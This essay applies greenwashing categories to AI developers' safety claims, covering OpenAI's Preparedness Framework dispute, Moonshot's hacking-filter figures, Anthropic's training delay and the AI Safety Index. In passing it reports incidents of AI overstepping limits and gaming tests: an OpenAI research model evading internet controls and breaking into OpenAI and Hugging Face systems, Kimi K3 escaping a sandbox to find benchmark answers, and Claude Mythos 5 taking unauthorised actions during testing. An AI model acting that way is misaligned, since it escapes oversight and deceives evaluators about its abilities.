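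Disagreement about what "safe" means is not limited to these companies. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has widened beyond its meaning in safety science to include milder harms and entirely new kinds of harm. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares a California bill, SB 1047, with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and concludes that a model that is safe by one standard might fail the other. A developer can therefore use "safe" sincerely and precisely and still mislead readers who understand the word differently, though naming the harm it has in mind is usually enough to prevent this.

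A promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows what a more testable claim would involve. OpenAI says it does not deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". It also says who judges this: an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. An outsider could find out whether these people had met, but would still need to know what counts as sufficient. For biological weapons, a testable version might read like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

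> Before we release a model that reaches our High threshold for biology, an outside assessor will give 20 people with basic laboratory training 40 hours each to try to defeat its safeguards. If more than one of them obtains a usable protocol for any agent on the assessor's list, we will not release the model. The assessor will publish the result within 30 days of our decision.

The new version specifies a threat, a test, a limit and a consequence, and someone other than OpenAI reports the result. The claim can still be checked even if the assessor keeps the list of agents secret. Two careful readers would probably agree on whether OpenAI had kept this promise.

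However, the rewritten promise is narrower than the original, which covers every risk the framework tracks. The new one covers only one kind of attacker and one kind of weapon, so a company could satisfy it while neglecting the rest. A fixed limit may also be wrong, because the science of testing models is young. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of binding themselves to a number. They ask only that developers publish in advance the kind of results that would suggest a higher risk, and developers could still revise their interpretation later. Even this weaker commitment would make "sufficiently minimized" partly checkable.

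### Fibbing

Few false statements about AI safety are proven. Most accusations are contested, and many turn on the meaning of the developer's words.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI was treating the new model as High risk in cybersecurity, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do.

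OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The system card adds that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity and was treating it as High as a precaution.

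The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model.

How to classify OpenAI's statement of compliance depends on what the rule requires. If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, as the Midas Project says, then the statement is false if OpenAI left them out, and the company's records would show whether it did. If the rule also requires long-range autonomy, the statement may be true, but it rests on a measurement that OpenAI says nobody can yet make definitively, so the better category is no proof. If the rule is ambiguous, the original fault was vagueness. A ruling by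 a court or regulator would settle what the framework required, and a better test of autonomy would help show whether the model met that condition. When Nolan asked, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, an earlier model, into a single week. It also calls Altman's response to a warning from the company's own safety researchers hollow: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." These are one side's allegations. Even if all of them were true, Altman's sentence would be hard to call a fib, since it admits a shortfall and promises an unspecified amount of work. The category would fit a statement about how long the testing had lasted,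 because dated test records could confirm or refute it.

The clearest example of a mistaken claim may involve no dishonesty. According to AI Lab Watch, Meta reasoned that its tests had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in one of its models. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but its tests had not established this. Read strictly, TerraChoice's definition makes Meta's claim about its tests a fib. Most people would hesitate to use that word for a poorly run test, so a neutral label such as "false claim" would suit AI better.

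False claims by an AI company are even harder for outsiders to detect than false claims on products in a shop. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. If a developer in that position had announced in mid-July that its research models could not reach the internet, very few people outside the affected companies could have shown that the claim was false.

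Developers' rules for disclosing their own failures affect how many false claims come to light. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says that any employee may propose publishing an incident and that its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This gives staff a way to correct a false public statement, but the group that settles disagreements is also part of the company.

### False labels

Readers can spot a fake label by checking the certifier's public list. A genuine label can still cover much less than people think, so readers also need to know its scope.

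People can easily read too much into a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. To certify a company, an auditor examines how it manages AI. The certificate does not show that anyone tested a particular model for dangerous abilities, or that the model would have passed. It is reasonable evidence that the company has a process for managing AI risk, but very weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

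In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its approach to safety risks as "informed by" national and international standards, including ISO 42001. This wording does not claim certification, so it is not a false label. A hurried reader might still take "informed by" to mean "certified", and then assume that a certified company's model is safe. To prevent the second mistake, a company that holds a certificate could print its scope beside the logo. The Federal Trade Commission's warning about unexplained seals gives some reason to expect such misreadings in AI as well.

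In-house labels, like the one on the aluminium foil TerraChoice describes, are a less obvious case. Anthropic grades models by "AI Safety Levels", and a newcomer who reads that a model requires "ASL-3" protections could easily suppose that an outside body set the grade. But Anthropic presents the levels as part of its own policy, so the suggestion of outside endorsement comes mostly from the official-sounding name, which is a weak reason to call the label false. A journalist who wrote that a model was "rated ASL-3" without saying who rated it would be more likely to mislead.

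Phrases such as "tested by" cause more trouble because they can be true yet give readers almost no information. Several developers share details of their tests with national AI safety institutes, and governments have also done some testing themselves. The US standards agency NIST, for example, published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. When an institute publishes its findings, readers can check what it tested and what it found. If readers are told only that a government institute tested a model before release, they don't know whether the institute had a few days or several months, whether it tested the model with or without its safeguards, or whether it was satisfied. The claim also sounds like approval, even though the institute may have no power to stop the release.

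*Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, finds that most omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. It proposes that each report include a card with these details. With such a card, a phrase like "tested by" could pass Scot Case's test for a legitimate label.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a partly similar arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that are to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site within the company. The published protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. If OpenAI later describes a model as "independently assessed", readers will be able to compare that description with the protocols. The most useful evidence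 will be what the assessors publish, especially any findings that OpenAI would have preferred to leave out.

Anthropic cites METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 in support of its low estimate of the risk that AI might speed up AI research. METR is a real organisation with a record of getting higher scores from a model than its developer did, so its agreement carries some weight, but only on that risk. To judge how strongly the testing supports the estimate, a reader would need METR's own account of its access, the time it spent and any reservations it had.

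## True AI safety claims that mislead by comparison or omission

A true safety claim can still mislead because of what the developer leaves out or compares its model with. Three of TerraChoice's sins cover such claims: the hidden trade-off, irrelevance and the lesser of two evils. To detect them, a reader needs information beyond the claim itself, such as an older model's score, what the law required that year or what a rival company would have done.

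### Moonshot's baselines

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training to limit misuse. On the company's own hacking test, the model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. But Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

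The tasks were realistic because they used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing.

Moonshot also tested V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from its rival DeepSeek. Each comparison answers a different question:

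| Compared with | Its score | K3.1 Pro's 81% is | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower | What did removing the data do? |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower | Is it the best open-weight hacker of the two? |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher | How much better is it than Moonshot's last model? |

The effect of the filtering should be judged against the version trained without it, because the two versions are otherwise similar. K3 is a poor baseline. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more computing power spent on post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased. By Moonshot's figures, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score without filtering, and the filtering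 reduced that gain by about a sixth.

Someone worried about attackers would instead ask what the new model lets them do that they could not do before. K3 is also open-weight, so its score is a fair starting point, and the release is a large step up from it. But attackers can also download DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better than K3.1 Pro and worse than the unfiltered version. If Moonshot's numbers are right, the filtering kept K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's model at hacking.

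Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This stated aim was modest, since a model could meet it while still being good at hacking.

Moonshot could truthfully have described the same results much more flatteringly by writing that its cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The Federal Trade Commission warns against similarly misleading percentages in its green marketing guides, using the example of a label that advertises "50% more recycled content than before" after the manufacturer has raised the recycled share from 2% to 3%.

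### Does disclosing the figures clear Moonshot?

Maier calls the reduction "more modest than the framing suggests", but also credits Moonshot with publishing a rare comparison of a model with and without a safeguard. A trade-off is not hidden if the company reports it. TerraChoice accepted evidence on a product's website, and someone applying its rules in the same spirit should conclude that Moonshot did not hide K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3.

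However, many people will read only a shortened version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the 81% and the 90.5%. It says the new model still outperformed its predecessor but omits K3's score, so a reader could easily imagine a small improvement when the gap was almost 48 points. Moonshot is not at fault for that omission, but a company can make it harder for an editor to drop a score by putting them all in one sentence.

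The scores apply only to the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone with the files could train it further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot removed. Moonshot cannot recall the files or update the safeguards on copies that other people run.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the comparison. They can test the released model, but they would need Moonshot's help to test the unfiltered version or repeat its in-house benchmark. Government testers could provide some of the missing evidence. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, covered K3's hacking abilities. If these bodies gave K3.1 Pro the same tests, readers would have a measure of the increase that did not depend on Moonshot.

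### When one kind of safety stands in for another

K3 had another problem that removing hacking data might not solve. In August, according to Constantin, it escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and looked online for a benchmark's answers. Moonshot's filtering makes the new model harder to misuse for hacking, but it does not show whether the model will stay inside a sandbox when leaving would help it finish a task.

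Amodei's November essay separates the risk that people misuse a model from the risk that they lose control of it. He writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can see what it is doing inside, and whether the developer is willing to hold it back. A reader can therefore infer little about control from good results on misuse.

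Claims about content filters can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer calls its assistant "safe" because a filter blocks 99% of requests for violent or sexual material. A school choosing a chatbot would find that useful. A company that wants to give the assistant access to its servers would also worry about whether it will delete files or use a password without authorisation. A filter that looks for forbidden words and topics could miss these actions, because each step may look like ordinary computer work.

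Developers have reported such behaviour. In September, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. No one could have predicted those actions from a score for blocking offensive content.

These examples resemble TerraChoice's example of energy-efficient printers whose makers did not mention hazardous materials. Both mislead by treating one attribute as representative of the whole product. The name "trade-off" is slightly misleading for both, because a manufacturer can often improve one attribute without making another worse.

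Every safety claim leaves out most risks, so a classifier needs some limit on which omissions count. Under TerraChoice's definition, an omission counts only if the claim suggests that the whole product is green and the missing issue matters at least as much as the one the claim mentions. Moonshot's statement about hacking does not meet the first condition because it does not call the model safe in general. The same statement under the heading "Our safest model yet" would be much closer to a hidden trade-off.

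### Legal duties presented as choices

The label "CFC-free" on a can of shaving gel was useful to shoppers until the law banned CFCs and made it irrelevant. Claims about publishing AI safety documents have lost relevance in a similar way.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Consider an invented statement from a large developer:

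> As part of our voluntary commitment to transparency, we publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

This claim could have been fair in 2024. If a company covered by SB 53 made it in December 2026, the word "voluntary" would be false or at least badly misleading, so the claim would fit fibbing better than irrelevance. Without that word, the claim would be true but would not distinguish the company from any large rival, as with the shaving gel.

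Real developers have been more careful than this invented one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, and immediately notes that California and New York law already require them to. It then describes what its own proposal would add, including regular reports on a developer's overall risk and reviews by independent evaluators. OpenAI says that some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond the law, and acknowledges that the law requires others. Both companies give readers a legal baseline, but OpenAI's readers still have to find out which practices go beyond it.

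It is harder to find out what the law required for AI than for shaving gel. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that publishes the same framework may be doing so by choice. Developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

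Disclosure laws also differ by jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but it lets them share much of their technical documentation only with regulators and companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes those documents does more than European law requires, even if California already requires it to publish similar information.

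TerraChoice advises manufacturers not to advertise a benefit that most competitors share, whether or not the law requires it. Amodei says that Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access like an employee's. "Voluntarily" seems fair, because he presents such evaluators as something legislation should require and apparently does not yet. But OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November, and if the other leading developers follow, the practice will no longer help anyone choose between them.

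It would be odd to criticise Anthropic for advertising a safety practice that its rivals have also adopted, since Anthropic says it wants them to copy its safety practices. Under the manufacturers' rule, a company that persuaded everyone else to adopt its best idea would have to stop advertising it. The rule makes sense as advice to buyers, who need to know how products differ today, but it is a poor way to judge who deserves credit for a practice. A classifier should treat these as separate questions.

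### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights, the files an attacker would need to steal to run it, and to improve its alignment, making it behave as people intend. He said the decision was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and did not follow from any particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

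In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay's length.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is how long one company waits to begin one training run. Dangerous capabilities may arrive almost as soon as before if other companies keep working, or if Anthropic makes up some of the time by continuing its research during the wait.

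Amodei's description makes it easy to confuse the delay's effect on Anthropic with its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. He announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" and called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His reason was that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, which is a good argument that the delay could hurt Anthropic competitively. A reader who takes it as an estimate of how much the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI will get a very different impression from the forecasters'.

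The announcement would usually count as irrelevant in TerraChoice's sense if rivals could say the same. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. So "we have paused training for safety" would not have distinguished Anthropic from OpenAI. A delay without a preceding incident is a narrower claim, and neither of the summer pauses matches it.

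Objecting that the modelled effect is small is different from calling the claim irrelevant. TerraChoice calls a claim irrelevant when it fails to distinguish one product from another, however large the benefit. A delay could distinguish Anthropic from every rival and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. None of the seven sins covers a benefit that is true and distinctive but very small. The trade commission's example of recycled content rising from 2% to 3% fits that complaint better, though it would apply only if Anthropic had led readers to expect a large effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

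The delay could be worthwhile for Anthropic's stated purpose even if it postpones nothing, because better protection against theft is valuable whenever the model is ready. To assess this, readers would need to know which security and alignment standards the company thought it had failed to meet in November and whether it had met them when training began, but "at least six weeks" gives only the delay's minimum length.

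Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects, including alignment. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that critics should also count the other costly steps that came with the delay. This is reasonable, since the 2-to-3-day estimate covers only the training delay. But "more than 100" is hard to interpret without knowing how large the employees' original teams were and how long they will be away.

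News coverage also confused what had been delayed. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a release, but the company had postponed the start of pretraining, and the models already on sale were unaffected. According to the headline, Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This rise is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that the delay was a sacrifice, although it does not show that the delay cost the company nothing, since investors may have liked something else in the announcement.

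### The careful developer at the frontier

Amodei's essays defend more than the delay. They defend the existence of a company that warns about powerful AI while building it. Critics could compare this to selling organic cigarettes, TerraChoice's standard example of a "lesser of two evils" that distracts buyers from the harm of the whole category. The defence rests on four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
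2. How developers build it makes a large difference to the risk.
3. This developer is more careful than those that would otherwise take its place.
4. Its presence makes other developers more careful, and this does more good than any acceleration it causes does harm.

If all four premises are true, the careful developer's existence lowers the overall risk, which is what Amodei says Anthropic set out to do. Someone deciding whether the company should be building frontier models at all needs every premise, while a buyer comparing two chatbots needs only some of them.

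**Someone will build it anyway.** In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By his account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so others would plausibly carry on without Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

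Anthropic itself does not treat the pace of AI development as fixed. In June, it said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause that development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The premise is therefore much stronger if it means that somebody will eventually build powerful AI than if it means that powerful AI would arrive just as soon without Anthropic. The arrival date matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs time.

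Hardly anyone disputes that how developers build AI affects its risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems. He objects to the stronger claim that good choices can make the risks "very small", which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument.

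Whether TerraChoice's cigarette example applies to AI depends on how much careful work reduces the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The careful developer has done something valuable but is still building something that most people would consider far too dangerous, which is the situation TerraChoice had in mind. If careful work reduces the chance to one in a million, the comparison with cigarettes no longer makes sense.

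**This developer is more careful.** The evidence for Anthropic includes the delay and its early commitment to embedded evaluators. Amodei also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

It also matters which companies Anthropic is being compared with when it is called more careful. The relevant ones are those that would gain the most if Anthropic closed, rather than the average AI company, but nobody can look up which companies those would be. Anthropic's staff and customers might go to OpenAI, which has also paused training and invited outside assessors, or to a company that does neither.

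One claim is that Anthropic improves other AI companies more than it speeds them up. Amodei calls the improvement a "Race to the Top." When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, which would give rival companies a false picture of what matters to recruits.

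It is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced OpenAI's decision to adopt embedded assessments. The assessments came after Anthropic's commitment, so they look like an example of the race to the top, but Amodei notes that a White House accord had also recommended similar steps across the industry.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and calls this "a real tension". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. He also notes the concession in Amodei's essay that a company can influence its rivals without leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic could then keep some of its good influence without leading, and speed up the field less. To show that leading is better, it would need some estimate of both effects, and neither side has measured either one.

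### Should careful people leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a similar dispute about individual employees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged staff who care about safety to leave. His advice conflicts with the same argument applied to individuals, that a careful employee at a frontier company is better than the careless one who would otherwise take the job.

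Amodei gave a developer's case on the other side in an essay the following month, arguing that people who build AI carefully can develop better safeguards, show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on competitors. If the most careful staff all left, their companies might well become less careful.

His account of recruitment can also support Bengio, though. If companies change their practices to attract people who care about safety, those people have bargaining power. Leaving is one way to use it, although one person resigning quietly is unlikely to achieve much. Whether they have more influence inside or outside the company probably depends on how many leave together, whether they explain why, and how easily the company can replace them.

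OpenAI gave a different answer in June, before Bengio wrote, arguing in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. This argument does not depend on OpenAI being more careful than anyone else, so it avoids the lesser of two evils, but it leaves open what a company should do while governments decide. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

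TerraChoice made an exception for farms that need insecticides, and some AI customers are in a similar position. A hospital that has already decided to use a frontier model has good reason to ask which developer is most careful, and a truthful answer does not distract it from a larger decision. The same answer would distract a legislator who is deciding whether companies should train such models at all. It would also distract many people who are not customers, because they share the risk of a catastrophe without having chosen the product.

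Amodei's essays do not fit the sin well, since he spends much of them warning readers about the risks of the whole category. An advertisement that called a model "the responsible choice" without mentioning those risks would fit much better, even if it relied on the same four premises.

### What readers need to know beforehand

The information needed to judge whether a claim is irrelevant is the easiest to find, because laws, the dates they take effect and rivals' publications are mostly public. Two people classifying a claim can therefore settle many disagreements by looking these up, provided they agree on the claim's date and the company it covers. The main exception is training compute that a company has not published.

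When a claim involves a hidden trade-off, the developer often has the missing information. Nobody outside Moonshot could have known the unfiltered model's score if the company had not disclosed it. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison with and without a safeguard. Adding the previous model's score would take them almost no extra work, since they would only have to run the same test on a model they already have.

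Readers cannot tell from documents alone whether a claim belongs under "lesser of two evils", because that depends on what would happen if the company did not exist. Forecasters can model parts of that scenario, as the AI Futures Project did for one delay. Two careful people could still read everything Anthropic has published, agree on what it means, and classify the company's defence differently because only one of them expects China to catch up within a year.

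## Claims about a company and claims about a product

A developer's claim to be careful needs different evidence from its claim about one model's test score. Delmas and Burbano similarly distinguish "firm-level" greenwashing, which concerns a company's practices, from product-level greenwashing, which concerns a product or service.

Delmas and Burbano's company-level example is General Electric, whose "Ecomagination" campaign advertised its environmental work while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They do not allege that any of the advertisements was false. The campaign misled by presenting the company as a friend of the environment despite this lobbying, which nobody could have discovered by testing a General Electric product.

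"The Drivers of Greenwashing" uses LG Electronics as its example of product-level greenwashing. Many of the company's refrigerators were certified as energy-efficient under Energy Star, a label backed by the US government. Ten of those models listed the wrong energy use and did not meet the standard. Anyone with the right equipment could detect the error, and LG could correct it without changing how it ran the rest of its business.

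An accurate claim about a company or one of its products can mislead people about the other. The *Greenwash Guide*, by the consultancy Futerra, lists "green products v dirty company" among its ten signs of greenwash and gives the example of efficient light bulbs made in a factory that pollutes rivers. The bulbs do save electricity, but a shopper would be wrong to infer that the manufacturer is clean.

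### The four-way chart

Delmas and Burbano also sort companies by how well they perform and whether they talk about it:

| | Bad environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Communicates positively** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **Says nothing** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A company can become a greenwashing firm in two ways. A silent polluter can start to advertise, or a vocal company with a good record can let its performance slip while it keeps advertising, even if its claims stay the same. The second would apply to an AI developer that published an accurate page about its safety practices in 2023 and left it up after cutting back those practices.

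The chart gives a whole company one position, whereas TerraChoice's sins apply to single claims. Delmas and Burbano regard all seven sins as product-level greenwashing and note that researchers have done less to categorise company-level greenwashing.

### Five company-level forms

*Fuzzy Reporting as a Way for a Company to Greenwash* (Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen, 2017) collects five forms of greenwashing. Four come from a 1992 Greenpeace book by Kenny Bruno, and the business scholar Pascual Berrone added the fifth, fuzzy reporting, in 2016.

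| Form | What the company does | What to check for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty business | Promotes a green product or practice that is not typical of its unsustainable core business | How much of its staff, money and computing power goes to safety |
| Ad bluster | Uses advertising to exaggerate an achievement or draw attention away from the main problem | What the safety work achieved, and what it cost compared with the publicity |
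| Political spin | Influences governments to obtain benefits at the expense of sustainability | Lobbying records and letters about bills |
| It's the law, stupid! | Advertises what the law already requires | What the law required on that date |
| Fuzzy reporting | Uses its own reports to twist the truth or improve its image | Whether its statements about one event agree |

"Dirty business" is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that a company's core business is inherently harmful. Critics who think nobody should build frontier models would put every frontier developer in this category, and the developers would reject that assumption. It is easier to apply Greenpeace's example of a company that boasts of small green research projects while spending most of its money on polluting activities. An outsider could make a similar comparison for an AI developer that published its spending on safety.

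Under Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen's wording of "political spin", a company could qualify by lobbying alone, even if it had never claimed to be green. Greenpeace's version, which General Electric fits exactly, requires a company to advertise or speak about its green commitments while it lobbies against environmental laws. Only Greenpeace's version describes a way of misleading people, so it is better for classifying claims.

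Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen applied the concept of fuzzy reporting to a coal spill. In January 2013 a barge belonging to the mining company Drummond began to sink off Colombia, and crews scooped coal into the sea to keep it afloat. The country's environmental regulator put the loss at about 1,870 tons. The researchers examined 109 company communications from the next three years and selected nine that dealt with the quantity. In seven of these, Drummond gave or implied a figure far below the regulator's, ranging from 35 tons in official testimony to 300–500 tons in its sustainability report. The other two gave no amount.

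This is a single case, and early estimates of an accident often change. But the company's interim chief executive gave a newspaper a figure of 300 tons in February, and its legal representative testified to 35 tons in April. That difference is difficult to explain as a gradual improvement in the estimate. The method should work well for AI incidents. A reader could choose one incident and one quantity, such as how long a model had unauthorised internet access, and compare every figure the developer gave to the public, regulators and investors.

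### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed company-level assessment of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, each choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

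| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
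| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. (In one sentence the institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that this grade requires.)

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, had also stopped answering the institute's survey. The institute's own positions also affect what it measures. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. Several panel members share the institute's serious concerns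 about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models because it gives too little credit for the safety controls that customers can add. This is partly a dispute about whether to assess the company or the product. If a bank ran a Mistral model very safely, that would be evidence about the bank's product but little evidence about Mistral's own practices.

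### Pledges that companies weakened

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic had promised to pause, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

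Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be a good reason not to make such a promise, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original one.

A company breaks a pledge by acting against it while it is still in force, and withdraws a pledge by changing the text first. If the company withdraws the pledge openly, its new policy can be accurate, but people who remember the old promise may still be misled, especially if the company publicized the promise more than the change. None of the five company-level forms covers a promise that the company made sincerely and later found too expensive to keep.

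A weaker pledge also does not show what a company will do. Months after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks. The Index does not cover this delay because its evidence ends in June.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

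OpenAI said it was integrating the group's work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do.

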